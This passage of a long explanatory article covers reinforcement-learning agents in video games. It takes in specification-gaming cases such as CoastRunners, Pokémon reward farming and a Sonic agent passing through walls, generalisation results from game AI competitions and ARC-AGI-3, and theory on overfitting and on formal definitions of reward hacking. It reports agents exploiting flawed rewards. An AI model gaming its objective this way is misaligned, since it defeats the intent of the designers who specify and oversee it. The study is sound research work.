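Researchers have gathered many such stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects anecdotes from people who work on digital evolution. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected cases of what they call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended.

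The collections are good evidence that the problem occurs across many games and algorithms but, like any single case, they cannot show how common it is. People report failures, such as the boat that circles in a lagoon, and nobody has counted the training runs that went as planned. The *Gym Retro* announcement has the same limitation, since it does not include the number of games that produced farming.

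Famous cases also recur. OpenAI's original post and DeepMind's discussion four years later both describe the same CoastRunners experiment. The collections probably also under-represent silent rewards, because an agent that never visits a Pokémon Center is easier to overlook than a burning boat.

The frequency of such exploits can only be estimated from studies that report every run. Pleines and colleagues do this, and their results suggest that the frequency depends heavily on details such as the starting Pokémon. The same healing reward led to endless battles when agents started with Bulbasaur, but agents that started with Squirtle typically avoided such exploits.

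### Would a better reward fix the problem?

One could argue that these cases are ordinary bugs. The designer of the CoastRunners agent could have prevented the circling in the lagoon by rewarding progress around the course. OpenAI also suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations or human feedback on their play, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

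The later history of *Pokémon Red* partly supports this view, since persistent work on the reward and the training set-up overcame the known failures. *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) announced an agent, trained with PPO, that completes the entire game. During development, its designers had the program teach and use Cut automatically, but they later removed that help. The agent therefore got past the tree that had stopped every agent in the study by Pleines and colleagues.

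However, the agent needed more than a better reward to win. According to *The Pokémon Environment*, the project's description of its set-up, the program still supplied unlimited money, threw away surplus items, solved the boulder-moving puzzles and handled travel across water. The designers also chose a first Pokémon that could learn Cut. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, they say that the agent has won with each of these aids removed individually, but that they had not yet managed a stable run with all of them off.

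The reward contained a good deal of knowledge about this game, and some rewards were tied to specific maps. One reader of the announcement objected that this "smuggles in" outside intelligence. The designers would like to remove many of these rewards but do not think they can without slowing down training.

Giving the true objective a much larger weight does not remove every side effect either. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) trained agents for battles between players with the reward

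$$R = r_{\text{hp}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{stat}} + r_{\text{faint}} + 100\,r_{\text{win}},$$

where the first three terms reward gains in health, in status effects such as poison, and in knocked-out opponents. Winning counts for far more than any of them, yet the agents tended to use healing moves in positions they had clearly lost. When no move can change the result, the winning term is the same for all of them and the small terms decide. This probably costs few victories, and the evidence for it is only qualitative.

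The bug-fixing reply is therefore right about a single, known game whose designers can watch the agent, notice a bad habit and change the reward. It is much weaker for levels that nobody has watched the agent play. Whidden's agent, for example, learned an exact sequence of moves from the start of the game that guaranteed catching the first wild Pokémon with one throw. The sequence worked because the game's random numbers depend on the player's inputs, so the same moves from the same start always give the same result. It would probably fail from a different start. Pleines and colleagues also began every episode from a fixed state and say that they did not address generalisation. They suggest varying the starting conditions with programs that randomise the game.

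## Competitions on levels the agents had not seen

Designers who run their own tests can choose to test agents only on levels the agents have seen, as Pleines and colleagues did with *Pokémon Red*. In a competition, the organisers pick the levels and can hide them until the entries are in.

### Mario AI: planners against learners

The Mario AI competition ran on *Infinite Mario Bros*, an open-source clone of *Super Mario Bros.* that generates its own levels. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, by the organisers Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, describes the set-up. Every 40 milliseconds, an entrant's program, called a controller, received a 22-by-22 grid of the area around Mario and a few other variables, and returned one of 16 actions. The controller's score was proportional to how far Mario got on 40 generated levels. The organisers fixed the random seeds only after the deadline.

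The competition had two rounds in 2009. In August, an evolved neural network scored 7,805 on new levels, about 17% less than a hand-written agent that only runs and jumps (9,361). The score counted only distance. The hand-written agent followed a fixed rule, so it had no training levels to overfit. In September, controllers that planned their moves with a search algorithm called A\* and a copy of the game engine cleared all 40 levels, while the best learned controller cleared 7.

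An A\* planner copies the current state of the game, simulates button presses from it and ranks each simulated state $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the time used so far and $h(n)$ is an optimistic estimate of the time still needed to get to the right. It keeps extending the state with the lowest total. No part of this comes from practice, so a new level poses no problem of transfer: the rules in the planner's copy of the engine hold on every level. The 2009 results therefore show how much an exact model of the game is worth. They do not show that the planners had learned something more general than the neural networks had.

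Searching for the fastest way to the right had solved every level, so the competition could no longer separate the best controllers. For 2010 the organisers changed the level generator to produce dead ends, places where the path forks and only one branch continues to the end of the level. Nothing shows in advance which branch continues, and a controller that picks the wrong one has to take Mario back.

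Dead ends are hard for A\* because a state deep inside one is further to the right than the fork, so the estimate $h$ puts it closer to the goal. Going back takes time and increases the estimate, so before the planner accepts the correct route, it has to examine every state with a lower total. These include nearly everything Mario could do inside the dead end. With 16 actions every 40 milliseconds, there are $16^{25}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to press the buttons for one second. Many of them lead to almost the same position, and a good program can discard duplicates, but Togelius and colleagues say that any straightforward version of A\* runs out of time.

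None of the nine controllers entered in 2010 cleared all the levels, and those that relied purely on search did worse than the year before. The winner was REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon. It used an evolved set of rules to choose high-level behaviour and A\* to plan how to carry it out. The designers froze the rules before submitting them, so this was zero-shot transfer. It is unclear how much the evolved rules contributed to the win, because REALM also had the planner.

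Controllers that learned while playing did badly in 2009, so the organisers created a separate learning track for them. Each controller played one level 10,000 times, and its score came from the 10,001st attempt. MarI/O's networks had about as much practice on Donut Plains 1, and they too were tested on the level they had trained on. Togelius and colleagues reasoned that a good controller should be able to clear any level unseen, but would usually need to know a level to clear it as fast as possible and with the highest score. The track thus rewarded the memorisation that the main competition was designed to exclude. It drew four entries in 2010, and the winner was a version of REALM that continued to evolve its rules during the practice runs.

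### Sonic: a reward for moving right

In 2018, OpenAI ran a competition on levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which a hedgehog runs through levels full of loops, levers and doors. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark used in the competition, which has 47 training levels and 11 test levels from three games. Most test levels reuse objects and textures from the training levels in a different layout.

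The reward was mostly a measure of distance, like MarI/O's fitness. If Sonic starts at $x_0$ and the level ends at $x_{\text{end}}$, the total reward when he is at $x$ is

$$R = 9000 \cdot \frac{x - x_0}{x_{\text{end}} - x_0} + B.$$

The bonus $B$ is zero until the agent finishes the level. Finishing instantly would earn 1,000, and the amount available falls steadily to zero at 4,500 steps (about five minutes of play), when the episode ends.

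With this formula, every step to the left reduces the score, but some levels cannot be finished without going left. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, Sonic runs right, has to turn back, and then runs right again along another path. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to get past the earlier rightmost point. This reward is deceptive because an agent that collects points as steadily as it can will stay at the turning point.

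Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their agents on a modified reward, which paid only for getting further right than before in the same episode:

$$r_t \propto \max\left(0,\; x_t - \max_{i<t} x_i\right).$$

Moving left no longer reduced the reward. They report a sizable improvement for one algorithm but give no figure, and point out that the modified reward still contains no information about when or how to go back. MarI/O's fitness function already used the rightmost position in this way, although it deducted points for the time a detour took.

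Discounting makes the remaining difficulty worse. Thirty seconds is about 450 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Nichol and colleagues used for PPO, a reward that far away counts for about 1% of its value, and one 20 seconds away counts for 5%. Their most successful PPO agent, trained on all 47 training levels including this one, averaged 1,338 points there, compared with 9,871 on the first act of Emerald Hill Zone. The low score is consistent with the difficulty of the stretch to the left, though there may be other reasons for it.

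Agents could also exploit a reward for moving right. OpenAI's announcement of the competition, *Retro Contest* (2018), shows an agent that learned to slip through the walls of a level and gain points by moving right.

The test was meant to measure whether experience on other levels makes an agent learn a new one faster, not zero-shot transfer. Each agent could train for a further million steps, about 18 hours of play, on every test level. Its score was the average over all episodes in that time, including the poor early ones. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and played each test level for one hour.

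| Player | Experience on training levels | Average score on test levels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |
| Joint PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Joint Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| JERK | No | 1,904 |
| PPO | No | 1,489 |

Rainbow is an improved form of Q-learning with a neural network. "Joint" means that one network first trained on all the training levels together. Joint training doubled PPO's score, so some of what the network learned carried over to the new levels. Rainbow gained only about 220 points, which is hardly more than the uncertainty in the two averages.

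JERK is a short script that does not use the screen as input. It runs right, jumps at random, goes left for a while whenever its reward has stopped rising, and repeats the button sequences that have scored best. It outscored every neural network on three of the 11 test levels. On one of them, Hydrocity Zone, it scored 2,613 points and the best network scored 1,250. A script with backtracking and exact replay built in can evidently get further on some levels than a network that has to learn to backtrack.

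Nichol and colleagues also tested the joint PPO network at intervals during training. Its zero-shot performance on the test levels barely rose after the first few million steps. After about 50 million steps, further training still improved its performance on the training levels but no longer helped on the test levels, even with the extra practice on them.

The contest received entries from 229 teams over two months. Entrants could see their agents' scores and videos on five levels, so they could tune their agents to those levels. The organisers therefore tested the top ten teams' agents on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The ranking changed only slightly, so tuning to the five visible levels had not determined the original order.

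The team Dharmaraja won with 4,692 points out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. It used joint PPO with colour images, more button combinations and an additional reward for reaching screens that looked new. The same kind of reward later caused Whidden's Pokémon agent to get stuck looking at water. The team "mistake" came second with 4,446 points, using a tuned Rainbow that had not trained on other levels. Alexandre Borghi, who entered as "aborg", came third with 4,430 points by adding levels from other Sonic games to joint PPO's training set. OpenAI's own joint PPO scored 4,070 on the same levels.

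OpenAI published no human score for these final levels. The human score of 7,438 in the table comes from a different set, so it cannot be compared directly with Dharmaraja's 4,692. Still, after two months of work, the best of 229 teams beat joint PPO by 622 points, whereas people had beaten it by more than 4,000 on the original test levels.

### Obstacle Tower: locked doors on the fifth floor

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) presented a 3D game in which the player climbs a tower under a time limit. As in Procgen, a seed determines the layout. Each floor consists of rooms with enemies, pits, keys, locked doors or puzzles in which the player pushes a block to a target. The agent sees an image of the scene, the number of keys it holds and the time left.

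The game has two reward functions. The sparse one gives 1 point per completed floor. The dense one adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. This is a simple case of reward shaping. The agents hardly learned anything with the sparse reward, so Juliani and colleagues used the dense one.

They trained agents on either a single tower or 100 towers, and tested both kinds under three conditions. The numbers below are the average number of floors completed. The human players were 15 employees of Unity, the company that made the game, who had five minutes of practice.

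| Player | One fixed tower | Unseen towers | Unseen towers in a new visual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Rainbow agent that trained on one tower completed seven floors there and one floor on other towers. Training on 100 towers more than tripled Rainbow's result on unseen towers but lowered its result on the fixed tower. The additional towers made almost no difference when the textures, shapes and lighting also changed. PPO gained nothing from the additional towers, perhaps because it had learned so little in the 20 million steps it was given.

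Agents trained on 100 towers stopped at floor 5, where locked doors first appear. Juliani and colleagues suspect that these agents could not remember which doors they had already found locked. They also suggest that the agent trained on one tower passed this point because it had memorised the way to the key.

In the Obstacle Tower Challenge that followed, entrants had 100 towers for training and Unity tested their agents on five others. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, entrants submitted nearly 3,000 agents in six months. Alex Nichol, first author of the Sonic benchmark, won with an average of 19.4 floors. The team Compscience.org averaged 16 and Songbin Choi 13.2. The next three averaged between 10 and 10.8.

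Nichol trained a classifier to recognise objects such as doors and boxes, and gave his agent a record of what it had seen in the last 50 steps. He then trained the agent to imitate human players and improved it with a variant of PPO that kept its behaviour close to theirs. Choi used a network with memory and mixed recordings of human play into the training. Both winners' use of memory is consistent with the suspicion that the early agents had lacked it, although both also made many other changes.

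The next obstacle was around floor 10. A Finnish team, UEFDL, trained separate networks for different parts of the tower and left out the one for floors 10 and above because it never learned to solve the puzzle there. Joe Booth, who came fourth, added demonstrations, which got his agent past floor 10 but not consistently.

Unity compares the winning result to that of experienced human players, but the comparison depends on which players are meant. The 15 employees had averaged about 15 floors in an earlier version that had at most 25, while Choi, who had played a great deal to record his demonstrations, estimated that humans reach around floor 30. The challenge also left out the hardest condition in the table, an unfamiliar visual style. Unity's first agents had failed so badly in that condition that the organisers tested only towers built by the same rules as the training towers.

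### GVGAI: one familiar level

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition was designed to stop entrants from tailoring their programs to a single game. In its learning track, agents had to learn simple 2D games without a copy of the game engine to plan with. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe both years of the track in *General Video Game AI*.

In 2017, each agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game and then played two other levels ten times each. A basic form of Q-learning beat the three other submissions. In 2018, the organisers announced three games in advance and released two levels of each. Entrants could train for as long as they liked before their agents faced three secret levels per game. There were only two entries, both from the same group in Frankfurt.

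The winner used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. In one of the games neither it nor any other learning agent scored a single point on any test level. On the six test levels of the other two games, an agent that pressed buttons at random outscored the winner on four. (The ranking considered the share of games won before points, and the random agent came third.)

The organisers also ran some standard algorithms for comparison. One of them, a Q-learning agent with a deep network, produced these scores on the secret levels of the first game:

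| Player | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Planner with a copy of the engine | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The deep Q-learning agent beat even the planner on level 3, but did about as well as random play on the other two levels. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that level 3 was very similar to one of the training levels. If the organisers had tested only on level 3, the agent would have appeared to generalise very well. Its average over all three levels, about 20 points, would also have hidden this difference.

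### Why a winning entry does not identify a cause

Entries in these competitions differed in many ways at once, and the entrants' accounts of what helped contradict each other. Dharmaraja listed colour images among the improvements in its winning Sonic agent, while Borghi tried them in a variant of the same algorithm and found they did not work. Both teams built on joint training, but another entrant, "mistake", reported that it lowered the scores of its Rainbow agent. Compscience.org changed the actions, the reward and the choice of training towers, and used 10 billion steps, but did not have time to measure what each change contributed.

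Comparisons between named algorithms are unreliable for the same reason. In tests by Juliani and colleagues, Rainbow completed four times as many floors of unseen towers as PPO, yet all three winners of the challenge used some form of PPO. In Towards Data Science's *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*, Booth says he switched from Rainbow to PPO because he suspected that the PPO originally tested lacked known optimisations. With those added, his agent scored 9.4 and briefly led the first round. The original gap had much to do with settings that the organisers had reused unchanged from Atari.

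### ARC-AGI-3: new games with no stated rules

In the competitions described so far, entrants knew which game they would face, or their agents could at least practise it. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, presents unfamiliar games without explaining their rules or goals. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid, takes actions and has to work out what they do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later levels are harder puzzles that recombine elements from earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), which proposes a method for such games, the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games on which the organisers test models, and 55 private games for a competition.

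The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces another system for playing these games, sets out the formula. If people need $h_\ell$ actions on level $\ell$ and the agent needs $a_\ell$, the level score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the human figure as the upper median, so the standard is somewhat more lenient than the typical successful player. Level $\ell$ has weight $\ell$. For an agent that finishes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the score for the game is

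$$S = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell},\; \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}\right).$$

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes only the first level can score at most 1/21, or 4.8%, however fast it is. If it finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as people do, it scores 25%, or 1% if it takes ten times as many. A very low score can therefore mean that an agent finished almost nothing or that it finished everything by trial and error. An agent can score 100% without matching people on every level, because finishing one level faster than people do can make up for a slower one.

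An agent trained by reinforcement learning led the small preview contest in 2025, which used three public and three private games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports its result as 12.58%. That figure is not comparable with later scores, which use the square of the agent's efficiency. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game, which suits a method that learns from many attempts. Such a method scores close to zero when efficiency is squared.

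Most of the prominent entrants since then have been large language models. They play through a harness, a program that shows the model the grid, sends its actions to the game and determines what it can remember from one turn to the next. Soon after the release, their scores were below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, reports ARC Prize's figures of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

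Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

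ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. Prize competition entries are a separate category and run under strict limits on computing power.

| Entrant | Published in 2026 | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
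| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | Provider Adapter harness | 100% |
| Tufa Labs | 4 December | Prize competition, private games | 72.56% |

The 62.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and is for the semi-private games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives the figure for the other harness and also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. The last row and the harness for GPT-6.2 come only from one news article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

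Other companies' models have caught up. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November. The ARC Prize table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models released in the same weeks, such as Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, remain far behind.

Astra's two results used the same model and differed only in the harness, so they come closer to isolating a cause than anything in the earlier competitions. The 37-point difference is due to what the harness let the model retain, and it is larger than most differences between rival entries in any of these contests.

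These results provide little evidence about how an agent trained on one game would cope with its next level. A PPO agent for Sonic starts with random weights and learns everything it can do from the levels it practises. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of other material, and it learns a new game mainly by keeping track of what has happened during play. When it reaches level 2, its notes or history still contain its experience of level 1, whereas MarI/O's network had only its evolved weights.

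Some systems build their own simulator of the game, something the Mario planners of 2009 were given. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Tycho, which can have a language model write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% in July, but on the public games, which its designers could study beforehand, and ARC Prize does not verify community entries.

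The organisers of the Sonic and Obstacle Tower competitions supplied a reward during play, but an ARC-AGI-3 game gives no running score for progress towards the goal. The agent has to infer the goal from what it sees and from when a level ends, so it can fail by misunderstanding the goal even without a misleading reward.

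## Theory: why few levels and a partial reward leave behaviour open

An agent can earn every available reward on its training levels and still follow a rule that fails on a new level.

Each level has a fork and a sign that shows the correct branch. The agent earns 1 point for taking that branch. The screen also shows 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features, such as whether there is a cloud above the fork or whether the number of bricks is even. Each feature varies at random from level to level, independently of the correct branch and of the other features, and the agent could use any of them to choose between left and right.

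A given feature matches the answer on a single level with probability 1/2. It matches on all $N$ training levels with probability $1/2^N$, so we expect $1000/2^N$ of the 1000 features to match on every training level.

| Training levels | Irrelevant features expected to match every time | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 31 | almost 100% |
| 10 | about 1 | 62% |
| 20 | about 0.001 | 0.1% |

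Suppose the cloud matched the answer on all five training levels. An agent that goes by the cloud is always right in training but right only half the time on new levels, while an agent that reads the sign is right on both. Both agents make the same choices in training and earn the same rewards, so the reward does not favour reading the sign. Which rule an agent learns depends on other things, such as its initial weights and how easily its network can detect each feature.

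Twenty levels may not be enough, because a network can also combine features. For example, it could go left if exactly one of two particular features is present. There are 499,500 rules of this kind, one for each pair of features, and about 490 of them would match by chance on ten levels and 0.5 on twenty. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on how many rules its network can represent, as well as on how much is on the screen.

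### Learning the levels instead of the game

An agent may also learn to recognise each training level and repeat what worked there. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by treating each training level as an "instance", a fixed table that gives the outcome of every possible sequence of actions. Within an instance, the same button presses always produce the same result, even where the game's rules involve chance. MarI/O's save state worked this way, as did the fixed start that let Whidden's agent learn a guaranteed catch in *Pokémon Red*.

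Bertran and colleagues assume that the levels are independent draws from one generator and that the agent sees only part of the game's state. A policy can raise its training return by recognising which training level it is in. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that has just met two enemies can know everything that follows. The best policy for the training set uses this information.

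Let $\pi_{\text{set}}$ be the best policy for a particular training set and $\pi_{\text{game}}$ the best policy for the game as a whole. Then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{set}}) \ge J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{game}}), \qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{game}}) \ge J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{set}}).$$

The policy the designer wants may therefore score below the maximum in training, and further optimisation can lead away from it.

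The inequalities alone do not show that the difference is large, but Bertran and colleagues construct a slot-machine game in which it is. One lever pays more often than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best of 20 levers pays 1 point on 60% of pulls and each of the others pays 1 point on 20%. Always pulling the best lever earns an average of 0.6 points per pull. A single training level fixes the outcome of every pull in advance, and at least one lever pays 99.4% of the time. An agent that memorises a paying lever for each pull, chosen at random if there are several, earns 0.99 points per pull in training but only about 0.26 on a new level.

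They also give an upper bound on the generalisation gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Gap}] \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{N}\, M}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training levels, and returns lie between $-C/2$ and $C/2$. $M$ is the mutual information between the training levels and the learned policy, which measures how much information the policy contains about those levels. The gap must be small if there are many levels or the policy contains little information about them. For 500 CoinRun levels with a coin worth 10 points, $C$ is 20, and the bound exceeds 10, the largest gap possible, once the policy contains more than about 90 bits about its levels. A large network can easily hold that much, so the bound is of little use for estimating the gap in practice.

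Bertran and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and compared them with an agent trained on unlimited levels.

| Agent | Return on the 500 levels | Return on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Penalty on large weights, parts of the image masked | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Ensemble of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

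The agent trained on unlimited levels scored lowest on the 500 levels and highest everywhere else, as the inequalities describe. When it finished one of the 500 levels, it took an average of 4.65 more steps than the standard agent, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. The difference varied widely between levels, but it fits the researchers' comparison with speedrunning, in which a player who has memorised a level can take jumps that would be reckless on a new one.

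Each of the ten policies in the ensemble learned from its own subset of the levels, but during training the agent acted on their average. A jump that was safe only on one subset's levels therefore had little influence on how the agent played. When each policy collected its own experience instead, the ensemble did worse on unseen levels.

### Uncertainty makes a visible game partly hidden

After ten levels of the fork game, the sign and, typically, one irrelevant feature will still match the answer. The two indicate different branches on half of all new levels, and the agent can't tell from its experience which to trust. If the game allows it, the sensible plan is to try one branch and turn back if it is wrong, but an agent that was always right in training has never had a reason to turn back.

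Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) generalise this observation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. The agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different ways the game might work. Training rules some of these out and leaves a posterior distribution over the rest. A new level is then like an episode of one of the remaining games, and the agent cannot tell which. Even if the screen shows the full state, the agent has not learned what some of it means.

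Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model of a game with hidden information, and "epistemic" means that the information is hidden only by the agent's lack of knowledge. If $D$ is what the agent experienced in training and $J_m(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in possible game $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_{\text{test}}(\pi) \mid D\right] = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\left[J_m(\pi)\right].$$

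The equation assumes that the real game is drawn from the agent's prior, and given that assumption, it follows almost directly from the definition of an expectation. It implies that the policy with the best expected return may need memory to learn from mistakes within an episode, and that without memory it may need to act partly at random. It may even choose actions that are not the best in any of the possible games.

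Their example of such an action is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows, even though a robot that read every map correctly would use the map in every zoo.

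To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned picture classification into a game. The agent sees an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for every mistake. A deep Q-learning agent learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess. Two variants matched its training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the categories in order of likelihood.

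Suppose the agent gives three categories probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and these are accurate. Trying the categories from most to least likely takes 0.4 wrong guesses per picture on average. The best random strategy that doesn't remember earlier guesses takes about 1.6. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess never finishes 30% of the pictures.

This may help explain why sampling actions worked much better than always taking the most likely one in Keshari's miner runs, but it doesn't explain why sampling did worse in fruitbot. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness can fail badly if it doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about.

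They then trained ensembles of four policies on overlapping random selections of 200 levels, with a penalty for disagreement between the policies. The combined policy gives weight to any action to which at least one member assigns high probability. It clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in three Procgen games (maze, heist and dodgeball) and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 levels of maze, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while the ensemble's return did not decline in this way.

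The ensembles' higher scores may not come from hedging, because the disagreement penalty also discourages memorising particular levels. Ghosh and colleagues call their method a crude approximation to the theory, with only a few samples from the posterior. After five levels of the fork game, the sign and about 31 irrelevant features all fit. Even a majority vote among these 32 rules is right on only 57% of new levels, so the agent would still need to notice its mistakes and turn back.

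Better training methods cannot always remove the uncertainty either. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, for some families of levels, no agent can work out the best policy for each level in advance, so a realistic aim is one policy that does well on average.

### Estimating value can encourage memorisation

PPO may also overfit because its policy and value function often share most of one network. The value function estimates the return still to come, and PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this sharing because the value function needs details of the level that the policy does not.

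"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" compares two levels of ninja, a Procgen platform game that pays 10 points at the end of a level. The opening screens have the same layout but different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. An ordinary PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first screen is worth about 9.8 points in the short level and 9.5 in the long one. The layout doesn't show how long the level is, so a network can predict both values accurately only by recognising the level, for example by its background. The policy can then use the same features and may come to depend on them.

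The argument applies best when levels differ in length, the agent sees only part of each level, and the reward comes at the end. The argument's last step may not hold, since a policy could ignore the background even if the network detects it.

Separating the networks alone does not work well, because the policy's training signal is too noisy to teach it useful features from images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage should depend less on the length of the level. Their full method also discouraged the policy network from learning features that reveal which of two screens came earlier in an episode.

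The experiments covered all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and ten runs each. The scores below are relative to PPO, which is set to 100. Phasic policy gradient, an earlier method, uses separate policy and value networks and periodically trains the policy network to predict value as well.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
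| Separate networks with advantage prediction | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| The same, with screen order hidden | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Hiding the order of the screens added only 1.4 points on unseen levels, far less than the variation between runs. Predicting advantage mattered more. In tests on four games, agents did worse when the policy network predicted value instead of advantage, or when one network predicted everything.

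Another experiment by Raileanu and Fergus provides weaker evidence. They trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate value estimates did better on unseen levels. But training on more levels makes the levels' lengths harder to memorise and improves generalisation anyway, so this correlation would appear even if the value function did no harm. They acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

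Measuring what the networks retain gives more direct evidence. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents with shared and separate networks on Procgen. With separate networks, the policy's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the value function's features contained 35% more. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that a simple classifier, given an ordinary agent's features, could identify which of 200 levels the agent was in 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Changing how often the agent practised each level reduced this to 23%, and the methods for which the classifier was less accurate also had smaller generalisation gaps.

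Still, value information is not always harmful. Garcin and colleagues point out that some earlier work found better generalisation when the policy network also learned about value, as it does in phasic policy gradient. They also state a bound on the gap that replaces the $M$ above with information about the current level, but this bound cannot hold for every policy. In the game with two identical doors, an agent that has memorised 1,000 levels has a gap of half the coin's value, but their formula would limit the gap to less than a quarter of that value, even if the agent's features identified each of the 1,000 levels perfectly.

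### When a partial reward can mislead

The reward was correct in all of these examples. A partial reward also leaves behaviour open on the training levels, because two policies that differ in something the designer cares about can earn the same reward, or the worse one can earn more.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with a true reward that captures everything the designer wants. They call the two hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

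$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose a designer cares about distance $d$, in tiles, and the number of coins $c$, each worth two tiles. The true return is $d + 2c$, but the agent's reward includes only $d$.

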